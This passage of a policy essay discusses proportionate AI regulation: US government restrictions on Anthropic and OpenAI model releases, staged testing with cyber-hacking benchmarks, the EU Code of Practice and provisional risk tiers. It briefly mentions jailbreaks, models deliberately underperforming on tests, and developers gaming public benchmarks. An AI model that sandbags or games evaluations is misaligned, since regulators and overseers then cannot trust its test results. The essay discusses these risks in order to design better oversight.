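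Commerce lifted the controls on terms closer to what a proportionate first step might have been. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. Commerce kept the right to restore the restrictions. The new classifier still inconveniences users by blocking more harmless requests during routine programming.

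Part of the problem was that there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first measure. The scale would be useful to a regulator, but someone other than the developer would have to do the scoring.

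### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government treated OpenAI more gently. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 while the administration built a framework for testing new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), the aim was to let intelligence agencies find threats before criminals and hostile governments got access.

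OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation (Fortune, 2026). The government therefore needed no legal power to make the request, and the executive order of 2 June disclaims any licensing requirement. But the request came less than two weeks after Commerce shut down a competitor's models. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary path. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the system is voluntary "in name only". The think tank persistently opposes the administration, but Kessler's remark supports its reading.

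The limited release does much better on the same three questions. It gave testers time before the public had access, when testing is most useful. Nobody lost a product they already relied on, and the government cleared the broad launch after 12 days. Whether the limits were necessary is harder to assess. OpenAI published test results that put the model below its own top tier for hacking, while the government published neither a finding that the model was dangerous nor any criteria for approving customers to use it.

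The government finished its framework for such releases in August but had not published it by October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. The senators had asked in August how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk. Until the government answers, developers can't know what evidence would end a preview, and outsiders can't tell whether 12 days was too long or too short for GPT-5.6.

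## Classifying in stages as evidence comes in

A regulator can apply proportionality before it knows how dangerous a model is if it starts with testing and sets the final duties later. An order to run a test is itself a burden, so EU law requires it to be suitable, necessary and balanced, like any other measure. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, work out what those conditions mean for tests of AI models. Their paper came out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models. Nine of the authors work there, according to the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026), but they wrote in a personal capacity, so the method doesn't bind the office.

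### Proportionality applied to tests

A test is suitable if it provides a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues give four criteria. The test should be realistic, with the incomplete information and untidy systems that an attacker would face. It should be sensitive, which rules out a test that every model passes or every model fails. It should be specific, measuring a skill that matters in a plausible path to harm. It should be rigorous, so that another tester would get a similar result. Mougan and colleagues leave the minimum to be judged case by case, with advice from scientists.

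A test is necessary if no other test provides at least as much information with less burden. The burden includes the money, staff time and computing power needed to build and run the test. It also includes intrusion, such as interrupting a service or giving testers access to sensitive parts of a model.

Suppose a regulator has four tests for the same danger and wants one that catches at least half of dangerous models. The figures are invented.

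| Test | Dangerous models caught | Burden on the developer | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | €1,000 | Unsuitable, because it misses too many |
| B | 70% | €5,000 | Suitable and necessary |
| C | 65% | €30,000 | Unnecessary, because B catches more for less |
| D | 90% | €100,000 | Suitable and necessary |

B and D both count as necessary because the regulator can't replace either one without losing information or adding to the burden. In the balancing step, the regulator chooses between them by weighing the extra 20 percentage points against the extra €95,000, taking into account how dangerous the model seems, how reliable that estimate is and how much the company can afford. Constraints that a company has imposed on itself count for less. For example, a developer that announced a launch date before testing its model would have a weak complaint about the delay.

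If nobody has estimated the risk yet, Mougan and colleagues suggest relying on early signs, such as the training data and the likely number of users. Testing then proceeds in stages. It could begin with multiple-choice questions, and a model that clearly fails them may need no more tests. If the results are unclear or worrying, or the model scores too high for the test to measure its ability, the developer moves on to longer and more realistic tests. This continues until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate. Mougan and colleagues argue that the procedure also respects the precautionary principle, because remaining doubt is a reason to run another test.

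### Three tests of hacking ability

The paper applies the method to the case of a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three existing tests.

The simplest is *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024), which uses a version of the web server Nginx with 14 planted flaws. For each flaw, the model receives the file that contains it, is told what kind of crash to cause and has up to 15 attempts. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses rebuilt versions of 25 real systems, containing 40 flaws that organisations had paid outsiders to report. Models have to find, exploit or repair the flaws. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 real flaws. In its main task, the model gets a short description of a flaw and all the program's code, typically more than 1,000 files, and has to write an input that triggers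 the flaw.

| Test | Burden | Best early result |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | About $1 to $327 to test one model | 93% of flaws triggered |
| BountyBench | Researchers set up each system by hand | 12.5% for finding flaws, 67.5% for exploiting, 90% for repairing |
| CyberGym | About $2 a task, or $3,000 for the whole set | 11.9% of flaws reproduced |

Mougan and colleagues consider all three necessary because each can provide some level of information that neither of the others can provide with less burden. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and the other two only if there were signs of higher risk.

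The price differences are too small to justify much of this caution for a leading developer. A company that spends millions of dollars on training can afford $3,000 for a test, or several times that for a newer, more expensive model. Its larger burdens are engineers' time, delays and giving outsiders access.

Building a test can cost far more than running it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which models try to break into. Experts spent five months building it, but the fastest successful run cost about $50, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). A government that builds such a test once and shares it with every developer can therefore get much better information while adding little to anyone's compliance costs.

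### Why failing an easy test is informative

To exploit an unknown flaw, an attacker normally has to find it in a large program and then work out how to trigger it. HonestCyberEval does most of the search for the model by pointing out the right file. A model that still can't trigger the flaw after 15 attempts is unlikely to be able to find and exploit one without that help. Success is much weaker evidence of danger, because a real attacker would have to find the right file alone.

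Claude 3.7 Sonnet was run on all three tests. It triggered 71% of the flaws in HonestCyberEval but reproduced only 11.9% in CyberGym. The two teams used different software and settings, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a regulator who had seen only the first score would have greatly overestimated the model.

Even so, a model can fail an easy test for reasons that have little to do with ability. Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI's o1-preview refused some tasks it later solved. In CyberGym, o4-mini often asked for permission instead of acting, which lowered its score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right weakness in one HonestCyberEval task but failed because the web address it wrote was too short to cause the crash. A human attacker working with the model could have lengthened it. Scores also depend on the software around the model. When the CyberGym team ran GPT-4.1 in four agent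 programs, each reproduced fewer than 10% of the flaws, but together they reproduced 18.5%.

A failure is therefore good evidence only if the testers have switched off refusals, tried more than one agent program and looked at near misses. These precautions add to the cost of the test, though it is probably still cheap.

### How much a cheap first test can miss

Staging saves money because systems that pass the first stage skip the full test, but any dangerous ones among them go undetected. Suppose 20 of 1,000 systems are dangerous. A quick screen flags 90% of dangerous systems and 40% of safe ones, while a full test flags 90% of dangerous systems and only 5% of safe ones. As before, each dangerous system in the light tier costs 200 and each safe one in the heavy tier costs 2.

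| | Full test for every system | Screen first, full test if flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests | 1,000 | 410 |
| Dangerous systems missed | 2 | 3.8 |
| Safe systems in the heavy tier | 49 | 19.6 |
| Total cost of mistakes | 498 | 799 |

Staging avoids 590 full tests, but its mistakes cost 301 more, so it is worthwhile only if a full test costs more than about 0.51, roughly a quarter of the cost of over-classifying one safe system. An expensive trial with human volunteers could easily exceed that threshold, but a $3,000 automated test probably doesn't.

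The calculation assumes that the two tests miss dangerous systems independently. If they missed the same two systems, losses from mistakes under staging would be only 439, and staging would be the better choice even if full tests were free. Researchers could measure the overlap by running both tests on models whose abilities they know, but Mougan and colleagues report no such comparison.

A regulator could also make the screen stricter by sending any model that succeeds even once to the next stage. But every model that Ristea and Mavroudis tested triggered at least one flaw, so this rule would have cleared none of them. Cheap screening is more promising for much weaker models, which may fail every task.

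### When to stop, and what counts as equal

Mougan and colleagues would stop testing once evaluators have "sufficient confidence", but they don't say how much is sufficient. They describe both the minimum information for a suitable test and the weighing of information against burden as open problems. A regulator could stop when no affordable test would change the tier. This rule would need an acceptable level of risk, which AI law doesn't set, and a reliable figure for how often each test misses danger.

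The regulator should also set the stopping rule before seeing any results. Otherwise a developer could ask for more tests after a worrying result and stop testing after a reassuring one. Under a workable rule, testing might end as soon as a model demonstrates the dangerous ability, or when the agreed tests are complete. If the tests are completed without such a demonstration, the evidence may still be ambiguous, so the regulator still needs a default tier.

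Judging necessity requires knowing when two tests are "equally effective", and Mougan and colleagues also leave open how to measure this. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, enough to estimate a success rate near 50% to within about 2.5 percentage points. BountyBench has only 40, so its margin is about 15 points. But BountyBench shows whether a model struggles to find flaws or to exploit them, and it includes faults such as letting one user delete another's project, while CyberGym concentrates on errors that crash programs. Neither test is better for every purpose, so a developer ordered to run the more expensive one could argue that the cheaper one would be enough. Mougan and colleagues note that EU courts leave regulators some discretion in complex technical assessments, which should help the regulator if it explains its choice.

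Even CyberGym doesn't test the whole path to harm, although Mougan and colleagues describe it as highly realistic for discovering and exploiting flaws from start to finish. Its main task gives the model a description of the flaw and asks it to make the program crash, which comes before taking control of it. A harder setting provides only the code, but Wang, Shi and colleagues warn that open-ended discovery is notoriously difficult to evaluate rigorously.

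### When the hardest test is too easy

Staged testing also needs a harder test than the one a model has just passed. The best score reported in *CyberGym* had risen to about 20% by the time the paper was published at a conference. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, and the model reproduced 83% of CyberGym's flaws. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that by July, fixed tests no longer showed how the best models behave in realistic conditions.

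In December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", as *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported. A regulator who recorded only whether models completed the break-in would have seen the results go from complete failure to complete success without warning. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for these runs, so the results show that the models have this ability but don't measure what an ordinary customer could do with it.

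Test results can also mislead if they come from the wrong version of a model. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, traces some of the doubts about Mythos Preview to tests of an early version that was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. A classification should therefore name the version tested and lapse when the developer substantially changes that version.

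### What the EU's Code of Practice already does

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already uses a form of staged testing. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk.

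Under the safety chapter, developers run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they choose in advance. A point might be a certain amount of training compute or a planned increase in users. Worrying results can lead to a full assessment, which every model needs before release anyway. The full assessment must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as a plausible attacker could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The code suggests testers need at least 20 business days for most risks. Qualified outsiders normally have to test the model too.

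The code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that people might get round. This is a sensible response to incomplete evidence, but the developer chooses the size of the margin.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation and some reporting by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. This is the code's clearest route to lighter duties, and it spares developers from repeating expensive tests on minor variants.

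The comparison is only as reliable as the reference model's own classification. A model already on the market when the code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without the full assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time to rely on a failed comparison when millions of people use the model.

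Small and medium-sized companies get simpler governance rules and can write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. This is a better way to take company size into account than California's revenue test, because smaller companies still have to test their models.

The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to cover only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that the compute threshold could soon apply to hundreds of models and asked for a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption of systemic risk.

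### Provisional classification

Staged testing does not settle which duties should apply during the tests. A provisional classification assigns a risk tier for a limited time and revises it as evidence arrives. It can combine four measures, which burden different people.

| Measure | Who pays | Evidence that leads to heavier duties | Evidence that leads to lighter duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum duties for every model | All developers, a little each | A serious incident or success on a screening test | None, because these duties are the floor |
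| A temporary tier with an expiry date | The developer in a heavy tier, the public in one that is too light | One verified dangerous ability | Repeated failures under strong testing, or similarity to a safe model |
| Staged release | The developer, and customers who have to wait | Misuse, or a safeguard that testers break | Safeguards that withstand independent attacks |
| Triggers fixed in advance | Whoever has to act when the trigger is met | An event named beforehand | Another event named beforehand |

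Minimum duties matter most for models that regulators have wrongly assumed to be safe. The code already commits its signatories to keep documentation for every general-purpose model and share information with the AI Office, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Act itself exempts many open-source models from its documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A duty to report serious incidents and a short screening test for a few dangerous abilities would fill the largest gaps. Even a small developer could pay for the test at HonestCyberEval's prices.

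Developers would soon learn to train their models for a public test, or to fail it deliberately. Vanschoren describes a safety benchmark called AI Luminate that mixes public and private prompts to make this harder. REACH shows that a regulator can demand a few basic tests even for substances sold in small quantities, but equally basic tests may not find the dangers of an AI model.

Temporary tiers work only if something happens when they expire. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration provisionally approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on condition that the company ran another trial. In 2019 the trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023. The EU's conditional approvals for medicines last one year, and the company has to apply for renewal. For AI, a light tier should similarly be replaced by a heavier one when it expires unless the developer supplies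 new evidence, which it can produce more easily than anyone else. A heavy tier should not lapse just because the regulator is late, but the regulator should have a deadline for answering a developer's evidence. Otherwise the provisional tier could become permanent, as some EPA reviews of new chemicals nearly have.

Moving a model to a lower risk class takes much more evidence than moving it to a higher one. One verified break-in is enough to move it up, but to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts at a task, testers would need about 300 independent attempts without a success. For the most capable models, it may therefore be more realistic to justify lighter duties with evidence about safeguards than by proving that the model lacks the ability.

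Staged release reduces harm while evidence is coming in. The code lists it as a possible safeguard, in which the developer first limits access to vetted users and then widens it as monitoring results arrive. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months and reported no strong evidence of misuse before the last step. This shows that a company can stage a release, but GPT-2 was too weak to show whether staging catches serious danger.

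The more recent limited releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 are also weak evidence about misuse, because only vetted partners had access. If 50 security companies use a model for a month without misusing it, we learn almost nothing about what an extortion gang would do with it. Wider access should depend on whether independent attackers can break the safeguards and whether defenders have repaired the flaws the model found. The weights must also stay private until the last stage.

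Fixing triggers in advance reduces the bargaining that begins when a rule becomes expensive. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes "if-then" rules for public bodies that use AI. A certain capability or pattern of incidents would automatically trigger stricter access controls or an independent review. Officials would also review the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework. The EU code goes partway by requiring developers to report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold.

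If a regulator had required outside testing in June 2025 for any model that reproduced at least half of CyberGym's flaws, the rule would not have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 11.9%. It would have covered Claude Opus 4.5, which later scored 51%. The 50% threshold would have been arbitrary, but the regulator would have set it before anyone knew which company would reach it first.

American banking law has used such triggers since 1991, requiring supervisors to restrict a bank as its capital falls below fixed levels. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised at the end of 2022, less than three months before it failed, because the measure left out most of the losses on its bonds. An AI trigger can fail in the same way if it measures the wrong ability, so the regulator also needs the power to act when no trigger has been met. The developer shouldn't be able to change a trigger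 by itself, as Anthropic could under its own policy.

Triggers for lighter duties need the same care. Under the EU code, a model is exempt from the security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense for a single model, since a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one already available. But a developer who publishes a dangerous model also exempts every weaker model from those commitments. A regulator could limit this by requiring evidence that the published model is harmless before exempting weaker ones.
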